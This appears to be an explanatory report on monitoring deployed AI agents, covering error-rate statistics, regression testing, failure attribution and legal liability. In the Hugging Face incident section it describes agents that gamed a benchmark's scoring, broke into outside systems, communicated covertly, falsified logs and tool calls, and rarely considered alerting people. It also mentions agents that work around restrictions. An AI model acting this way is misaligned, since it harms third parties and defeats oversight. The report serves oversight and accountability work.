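- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
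- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. The percentages do not show how many of these had no person involved. If irreversible actions got the same supervision as the rest, the number would be about 2,200, but it could be anywhere from zero to 8,000.

The rate of irreversible actions depends on whether it is measured per call or per task. An agent that makes 124 harmless calls and then emails a customer has a rate of 0.8% per call and 100% per task. Anthropic could not calculate a rate per task because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. Its sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

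Claude's classifications are also uncertain. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, but the staff checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits. If Claude wrongly classed just 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, these errors would make up more than half of the 0.8% of actions classed as irreversible. Anthropic also cannot tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were tests.

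These figures indicate that most calls to Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026 carried little risk. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The figures provide little evidence about how often agents make mistakes, because Anthropic did not count how many actions were wrong.

### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic can see more of how people use agents in Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops.

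| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, and losing manual approval may matter less than it seems because, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges, users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests.

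But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more input, rather than because they supervise more closely. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day.

Users don't always interrupt because the agent has made an error. In 32% of cases they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not measure what share of the agent's errors users caught. Interruption also works better for programming, where a user can often undo a change, than for refunds, where the money may already be gone.

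*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check on Anthropic's figures. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They objected to another 45.7% of turns after the agent had finished, so a deployer that counted only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of the objections.

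The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The programmers in their study are early adopters who chose to publish their work, which may explain some of the difference.

*SWE-chat* also shows that a low reversal rate does not prove an agent is safe. When people and agents wrote code together, 55.9% of the agent's code reached the saved project. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, the share rose to 65.0%, but each line was about three times as likely to introduce a security weakness that an automated scanner could find. Users may have kept more of the code because they checked it less.

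### How serious the errors are

Averages can hide serious errors when an agent is in use, just as they do in tests, so *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes sorting the failures found in monitoring by their severity.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did this for 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. They found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done:

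| Consequence | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 cases) |
| No damage, or impossible to tell | 0.99% |

In most of the 11 most severe cases, the agent exceeded its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. That is about one case per 1,900 sessions, but the count is uncertain because the automated judge's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes. If just 1% of the 1,361 cases labelled as easily reversed damage were actually hard to reverse, the count would more than double. The study also misses every error that a programmer fixed without telling the agent.

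Tang and colleagues point out that the low rate of serious damage partly reflects the programmers' vigilance. Of the problems that the logs show were solved, the agent corrected only 3% without a complaint from the programmer. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, so a deployer that tracked only the total would have seen steady improvement, but broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the objections.

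OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that this monitoring covered 99.9% of their traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases. It had found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately poor work).

The 99.9% figure is the share of traffic that OpenAI monitors, not the share of misbehaviour it detects. OpenAI said that its monitor had caught everything employees reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI also found no sabotage, but that result is hard to turn into an error bound because, without any real cases, OpenAI cannot measure how many its monitor would miss.

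OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.5 used four severity levels and included 21 transcripts at the third level. Although a sample of that size can reveal a poor monitor, it is too small to show that a monitor is very good. Even a monitor that flagged all 21 could still miss up to 13% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

### Detecting a change after an update

An update can make an agent worse in some ways even if the new model is more capable, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6's unwanted actions in coding work. To detect such a change, a retailer can have staff audit a random sample of refunds before the update and another sample after it. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the higher rate it wants to detect, each sample needs about

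n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

| Rise in the error rate | Refunds to audit in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | About 700 |
| 0.5% to 1% | About 3,700 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | About 68,000 |

At 1,000 refunds a day, the last comparison would require staff to check every refund for more than two months before the update and more than two months after it.

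Suppose the retailer audits 3,700 refunds in each period and finds 18 errors before the update and 33 after it. The error rate in the audits has risen from 0.49% to 0.89%. If the update had made no difference, each of the 51 errors would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of 33 or more falling in the second would be 2.4%. This is good evidence that the error rate rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.78 percentage points.

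*AgentAssay* (2026) recommends reporting a decline only if it is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum chosen in advance. This decline qualifies if the minimum is 0.2 points. The rule prevents alarms over trivial differences that are significant only because the sample is large, but it is unsuitable for grave errors. If the updated agent pays an account that the payment tool should have blocked, the retailer should investigate immediately. A retailer that checks its results every day also needs a confidence sequence.

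Comparing results before and after an update can mislead if customers' requests change at the same time. An update just before Christmas, for instance, would coincide with a rush of gift returns. The retailer could instead assign each request at random to the old or new version, or run both versions on the same past requests in a copy of its systems.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the second approach to find out whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. They adapt a statistical test from 1947, McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two versions get different results. Here is how it might look for 1,700 refunds:

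| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,681 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 7 |

On the same 1,700 refunds, the old version made 9 errors and the new one made 17. Their results differed on 12 refunds, and the new version was wrong on 10 of them. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of it being wrong on 10 or more would be 1.9%. If the errors had come from two separate samples of 1,700 refunds, the corresponding chance would be 8.4%, and the retailer might have dismissed the difference.

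Testing the versions on the same requests helps because the seven errors they share cancel out. It would help little if they failed on entirely different refunds. A few differences are normal even when nothing important has changed, so Kübler and colleagues look for an imbalance between improvements and declines. They could confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

Individual cases matter even when the average improves, as the earlier banking-support results showed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measure, including the new model's confidence, consistently predicted which questions a model would start getting wrong after an update. Staff should therefore read the ten refunds that only the new version got wrong. If all ten involve foreign currencies, the retailer could keep the update and send foreign-currency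 refund requests to staff.

### What the developer, deployer and customer can see

No single party sees everything that happens when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a retailer's refund agent sends $40 to the wrong account. The model's developer sees the request from the retailer's software and the model's reply, which calls the refund tool. The retailer can connect that call to an order, a payment and perhaps a complaint. The customer sees only that the $40 hasn't arrived, and may not know that an agent made the decision. If the agent had instead shown the customer's address to a stranger, the customer might not have noticed anything wrong.

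This visibility gap makes rare faults hard to recognise. An error affecting one refund in 100,000 would appear about once every three months at a retailer with 30,000 refunds a month, and the retailer would probably treat it as a one-off. Across 100 such retailers, it would happen 30 times a month. Only the developer handles all those calls, but it cannot tell that the payments were wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not see human review in a customer's own systems, so the developer may also miss the corrections.

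Sharing information would help, but Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data, companies want to protect trade secrets, and few have an incentive to report incidents. A retailer can share some information itself by telling customers when an agent handled their request and giving them a reference number that staff can use to find the trajectory. It can also send the developer the trajectories of confirmed errors, with personal details removed.

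The NIST report, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. It mainly catalogues problems, including the lack of trusted guidelines, and does not give deployers a procedure to follow. It does not specify who should monitor a system, how often, or what should trigger a new evaluation.

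Workshop participants called for a baseline measured at the start and a threshold for corrective action. The retailer could use its audited error rate of 0.49% before the update as the baseline and its error budget of 150 wrong refunds a month as the threshold. At 30,000 refunds a month, the post-update error rate of 0.89% would produce about 267 wrong refunds. The budget would therefore run out a little over halfway through the month, and staff would have to start approving refunds again.

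## Finding which step caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a failure. The component may be a model, a tool, an instruction, or one of several agents that share a task. Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that an agent can fail silently. An early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

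### The earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure

The usual test of a cause comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed trajectory, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. Writing Z = 1 for a failure and Z = 0 for a success, a mistake at step t is decisive if

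Z(original trajectory) = 1 and Z(trajectory with step t corrected) = 0

If a trajectory contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. A reader records the amount on each invoice, a checker compares it with the order, and a payer sends the money. An invoice for $1,250 arrives and the reader records $12,500. The checker approves this without looking at the order, and the payer sends $12,500. The payer had the last chance to stop the overpayment, but correcting any of the three steps would have prevented it, so the test selects the reader, which made the first error.

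Neither of them contributed most. Suppose the reader misreads one invoice in 100, and the checker normally catches 95% of misread amounts. The payer has no instruction to check amounts, but queries 20% of the wrong ones that reach it. The chance of a wrong payment then rises as follows:

| Point in the trajectory | Chance of a wrong payment | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader acts | 0.04% | |
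| After the reader records $12,500 | 4% | 4 points |
| After the checker approves it | 80% | 76 points |
| After the payer sends the money | 100% | 20 points |

By this measure, the checker contributed most. Each answer suggests a different repair: a better invoice reader, software that compares every amount with the order, or a limit on what the payer may send. The company can make all three, but a benchmark with one correct answer per failure can list only one agent as the cause.

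Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would attribute the failure to the checker. Under their rule, a component with the explicit job of catching an error is responsible for the failure if it misses that error, because the task could still have succeeded until then. The two rules can give different results for the same trajectory, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

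### How accurate automatic attribution is

Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, in May 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents answering questions that required web browsing and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

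The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model do the same job:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trajectory and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trajectory contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

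The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the longer trajectories, which all came from one hand-built system, the best method identified the correct step only 8.8% of the time.

Later studies got better results. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark of 220 failures with much fuller records. In October, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested a new method on 1,228 failures. The same month, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When, whose short trajectories average nine steps and long ones 29.

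| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Natural, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural, short | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Natural, long | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Deliberately inserted (one of three sets) | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Natural, short | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Natural, long | 57–82% | 25–39% |

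Chen and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task. When the method ran without the answers, which is closer to a deployer's situation, it found the step that caused the failure 26.1% of the time.

BLADE looks at how information passes between steps. A judge model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the later step used that information correctly. In one example, a calculation correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. That agent introduced the error, and any agent that repeats it only passes it on. The distinction also helps with the invoice, though a checker that passes on an error has still failed at its job.

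Averaged over five sets of failures, BLADE found the right step 57.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the same judge reading each trajectory at once. Both averages overstate accuracy on natural failures, because three of the five sets contain errors that researchers inserted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on inserted errors than on natural failures.

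Zheng and colleagues' results for long trajectories are imprecise. Their percentages imply that they tested only about 28, so the gap between the best model (39%) and the worst (25%) is four trajectories. They also found that small models may hold more information about a failure than they give in their answers. When asked directly, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of short trajectories, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 48%. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may partly have learned where in a trajectory the labelled errors tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounder in this kind of test, and therefore reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position alone.

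For natural failures, the best current methods identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time. They identify the right step in about half of short trajectories and a third of long ones. This is accurate enough to help a reviewer decide where to start reading, but not to justify replacing a component without other evidence.

### Why experts name different steps

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 trajectories and disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

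The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. If a question could be answered by searching the web or by writing code, an expert who expects a search may blame the decision to write code, while one who thinks code was sensible may blame a later step. In the invoice case, two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to blame the reader for making a reading error or the checker for missing it.

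When two experts blame different steps for a failure, a benchmark that accepts only one label counts one of them as wrong. If they disagree on 60% of failures, a tool that reasoned exactly like the first expert would score only 40% against the second expert's labels. According to In and colleagues, language models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because of this flaw, not because they lacked ability. When they sampled several answers from a model, those answers covered many of the experts' different views.

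That conclusion is probably too strong. A model that gives several answers has more chances to match an expert, and experts don't always disagree so much. Before any discussion, agreement between Chen and colleagues' experts was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their rule about components whose job is to catch errors may have raised agreement, but they also used different trajectories, which could account for some of the difference.

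A method from In and colleagues ranks each step by the share of experts who blame it for the failure. A retailer could do the same with two or three reviewers and start with the steps they all blame. Where the reviewers disagree, the retailer may need to decide which component is responsible for catching that kind of error.

### What the record must contain

Reviewers cannot identify the cause of a failure if the record omits it. Who&When mostly records what agents wrote, without the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

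They also removed parts of their own records to see how much accuracy fell. With full records, their method found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without each agent's inputs, and to 17% when they also removed the description of the system and its agents. Accuracy at identifying the agent at fault fell less, from 66% to 54%, probably because a reviewer can often guess it from the agents' roles.

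A deployer whose agents spend money needs at least these records:

| Record | What it could show in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether anyone told the checker to compare invoices with orders |
| Everything each agent received | Whether the checker had the order |
| Tool calls, results and error messages | Whether the scanning tool returned $1,250 or $12,500 |
| Permissions | Whether the payer could send $12,500 without approval |
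| Model and software versions | Whether the agents now in use could make the same mistake |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what they saw |

Chen and colleagues' format covers the agents' instructions, inputs, tool results and configuration. It has no separate entries for permissions or approvals, so their experiment does not show how much such entries would help. Permissions and approvals matter less for agents answering test questions than for agents making payments.

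### What a replay can show

Finding the cause of a failure requires knowing what would have happened if a step had gone differently, which even a full record of the run does not show. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a trajectory cannot separate a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. They cite an analysis of 150 trajectories in which agents often failed to check their work even when the task succeeded.

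Their remedy is to restore the system to a saved point in the task, change one thing the agent sees, and let it continue. The company could restore its system to the moment before the checker acts, replace $12,500 with $1,250, and see what the payer sends. It would have to use a copy of the payment system so no real money moves.

Restoring the system exactly is difficult because a saved copy can leave out details that affect later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration with a fixed script in place of a language model, using tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each one. The replay differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they restored that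 too, every replay matched.

Comparing replays with each other would have missed the problem, because five replays of the same saved state always agreed. Checking the final result would also have missed it, since the result was the same in every case even though the steps differed. A tester therefore has to compare each step of an unchanged replay with the original run.

An exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on the developer's computers, because the model can respond differently to the same input. A single replay then proves little. In the invoice example, the payer queries a wrong amount 20% of the time, so one replay in five would end well even if nobody corrected anything. The company could run 20 replays with the wrong amount and 20 with the right one. If 4 of the first group and 19 of the second ended in a correct payment, the amount would clearly matter.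 Comparing the groups estimates how much correcting the amount changes the chance of success, but it cannot establish what would have happened on the day of the overpayment.

Replays also cast doubt on labels that people or models assign by reading a trajectory. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested such labels in 47 trajectories by estimating the chance of success just before and just after each labelled step, with at least 16 continuations from each point. At about two-thirds of the labelled steps, the estimated chance did not fall. The labels tended to mark the step where an agent stated or acted on a wrong idea, but the chance of success had usually fallen earlier. With 16 continuations from each point, random variation could hide a small fall, though probably not a large one in so many cases.

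The saved state also limits what a replay measures. If the company corrects the amount in the agents' messages after the money has left the account, the replay shows how the agents respond to the correction once the damage has happened. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the company has to restart from a point before the invoice was read. Chen and colleagues found that adding replays raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

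### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a particular weakness in a program. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening.

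OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

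The investigators had unusually rich evidence: the agents' messages and about 1,300 trajectories, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. To check how complete this evidence was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

#### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to pass. OpenAI had initially given an incomplete explanation, reporting that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

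This conclusion is plausible but rests partly on an AI model's tags of the agents' motives, which METR did not have time to inspect in detail. The model tagged 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories, so these counts barely separate the two explanations. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scoring for about 60% and solutions or trajectories for about 30%, but METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases. The agents' own reasoning somewhat supports the conclusion, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

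The agents also wrongly thought the scorer would check their trajectories and reject answers obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the expected answers, which they had worked out within hours.

#### How far to trust the records

Because of this belief, many agents tried to falsify their own trajectories. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the trajectories METR read, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. Deployers therefore have good reason to keep their records where the agent cannot change them.

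Even with separate storage, about 7% of the trajectories contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the record showed a command or result that was not the real one. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A company that suspects its payment agent of faking tool calls could compare the agent's trajectory with the bank's records.

The investigators could not read all the trajectories because many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

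#### Several causes, and no way to test them

The incident has several possible causes, just as the overpaid invoice does:

- The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.
- The agents shared an internal software store in which they could leave messages for one another.
- OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days.
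- Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and usually continued. One gave as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".
- No agent that METR examined tried to alert a person, and only three to six even considered it.

Correcting any of these might have prevented the attack or made it smaller. Legal causation is a separate question, which California's lawsuit against OpenAI may raise.

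An earlier repair addressed only one cause, and the problem returned. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and were using the store to exchange messages. After their activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI worked on the flaw that had given them this access and replaced the store, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again, because doing so required only the ordinary permission to install software.

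METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also could not test the possible causes by rerunning the main model with solvable tasks or without the message board, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

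## Deciding who is responsible for the harm

Finding the step that caused a failure does not settle who has to pay for it. Suppose a retailer's refund agent sends a customer's $2,000 refund to a stranger. An investigation may show that the model misread an account number, but the customer can claim the refund without knowing that, because paying somebody else did not cancel the retailer's debt. The technical cause matters more if the retailer wants to recover its loss from the developer of the model or the maker of the payment tool.

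The law differs between countries and between US states, but most disputes over an agent's mistakes turn on one of these questions:

| Question | What decides it | How an error rate matters |
|---|---|---|
| Was a company negligent? | Whether it took reasonable care, and whether its failure to do so caused the loss | It helps show whether the harm was foreseeable and a precaution worth its cost |
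| Was the product defective? | Whether it was as safe as people could expect | A low rate helps less, because the claim concerns a particular fault |
| Did a company mislead someone or break a promise? | What it stated or agreed to | Usually little, because one false statement or broken promise can be enough |
| Did the user authorise the action? | The user's instructions and permissions | Little, because the answer depends on one particular task |

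### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In common law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The relationship begins when the principal asks the agent to act, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent. For example, when a broker sells a house for its owner, the owner must honour what the broker agrees to within the limits of the job, and the broker owes the owner duties such as loyalty and care.

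Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents do not fit this relationship. The simplest reason, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, is that software is not a legal actor. It cannot make an agreement or lose a licence, and because it cannot own property, it cannot compensate a victim. The threat of a lawsuit, which might make a broker more careful, has no such effect on software.

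Control over an AI agent is also divided, unlike control over a broker, who takes instructions from the owner. The agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the business that wrote its instructions and the person typing the request. That person cannot see or change most of what the others decide.

A company that supplies an AI agent can still be someone's legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a literary agency whose software pitches novels to publishers. The agency is the author's legal agent and remains responsible for what its software sends. By contrast, a traveller who books through an airline's AI agent is dealing with the airline, much as if they had spoken to its staff. Similarly, a retailer's refund agent does the retailer's work, even though the customer uses it.

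A defendant gains little by blaming the software, and California has ruled out one version of that argument by statute. Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves other defences open, including that the defendant did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Error rates are useful evidence of whether the harm was foreseeable.

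### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes them a loss. One way to judge whether a missing precaution was reasonable is to compare its cost with the harm it would have prevented. US lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. For an agent, a precaution is worth taking if

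cost of precaution < number of actions × error rate × average loss × share of errors prevented

Suppose the retailer's agent issues 50,000 refunds a year with an error rate of 0.2%, and each error costs $80. The expected loss is 50,000 × 0.002 × $80, or $8,000 a year. A check that costs $5,000 a year and stops 90% of the errors would prevent $7,200 of that loss. Because the check saves more than it costs, a customer who loses money has a good argument that the retailer should have installed it.

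The formula does not require a perfect agent. Once the check is in place, the remaining ten errors cost $800 a year, so a second $5,000 check would cost more than it could save. The same would be true of the first check if the error rate were below about 0.14%.

A retailer may not be able to prove that its error rate is so low. A test of 598 refunds without an error leaves a 95% upper bound of 0.5%, and at that rate the check would prevent $18,000 of losses a year. Lowering the bound to 0.14% would take about 2,160 error-free refunds. However, civil courts generally decide what is more likely than not, a lower standard than 95% confidence. A court might accept a much smaller test as evidence, or might ignore a large one whose refunds did not resemble the customer's.

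An evaluator who looks only at the average loss of $80 can also miss a better precaution. If three of the 100 errors cost $2,000 each, they account for $6,000 of the $8,000 total loss. A payment limit that cost $1,000 and stopped only those three would be better value than the general check.

The comparison includes losses that fall on other people. Suppose customers lose $8,000 a year and the retailer reimburses only a quarter of that, because the other customers never notice the errors or give up on claiming. The retailer pays $2,000 a year, so a manager who looked only at the company's accounts would refuse to spend $5,000 on a check. Making the retailer liable for the full $8,000 gives the manager a reason to install the check, if customers find the errors and claim.

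Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and some harms, such as giving a customer's address to a violent former partner, have no obvious price. Courts also consider what others in the same trade do. Cheong and colleagues point out that a court can measure a surgeon or a broker against standards developed through licensing, professional codes and earlier lawsuits, but nothing similar exists for AI agents. A benchmark score ranks models under test conditions and does not establish what a careful agent would have done with this customer's refund. Until standards develop, the error rate of the retailer's own staff may be one of the more useful comparisons, if the retailer has measured it.

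### What a known error rate proves

Negligence normally covers only harm that a reasonable company could have foreseen. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% will make about 100 errors in 50,000 refunds, so a retailer that has measured this rate cannot claim that the next wrong refund was unforeseeable. It can still argue that it took every worthwhile precaution, and the same measurement would support that argument.

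A company might prefer not to measure something that a customer's lawyer could later use, but it can still be negligent over risks it should have known about. Missing evidence can also count against it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline disputed a customer's figure for a fare but produced no figure of its own. The tribunal inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped it, and used the customer's figure.

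On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The lawsuit relies heavily on warning signs. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

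More than 80 incidents would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew such failures could happen. That count would not show that an ordinary precaution could have stopped the July attack, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of tests. The gap between 80 and 27 supports the separate claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Different definitions of an incident could explain part of the gap, and the court may have to examine them.

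California's suit alleges a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share, and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It is not a negligence claim by Hugging Face. The state wants court orders that change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting eighty incidents would bring it to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but counting every user who saw a misleading statement could make it enormous.

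OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who points to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

### Why a good average is a weak answer to a defect claim

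A product-defect claim concerns the condition of the product, and under strict liability the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If one bottle in a million explodes and injures someone, the bottler cannot defend itself by showing that the other 999,999 did not explode.

The comparison between bottles and software is imperfect because every customer gets the same program. A claimant therefore cannot point to one defective copy and has to identify a fault in the design, the training or the warnings. But they can define that fault narrowly. Suppose the retailer's agent is right 99.8% of the time overall, but all 100 of its errors occur among 400 foreign-currency refunds, so it gets a quarter of those wrong. The claimant can describe the agent as defective for foreign-currency refunds, and its overall accuracy does not rebut that claim.

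Averages matter somewhat more where a court asks, as many US courts do, whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The developer could then show that the claimant's alternative would fix the foreign-currency errors but cause more errors elsewhere. This makes the dispute similar to the cost comparison in negligence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect instead. Such cases would then be treated more like the exploding bottle, where a good average matters least.

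The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Cheong and colleagues describe it as combining strict liability with presumptions that help people who lack access to the company's information. For example, if a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can still try to prove otherwise.

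The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it will not help the customer whose refund went to a stranger. It would be more likely to apply if an agent deleted a family's only copy of its photographs.

### The deployer's own statements and contracts

*Moffatt* remains one of the clearest decisions on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. The airline refused the discount because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

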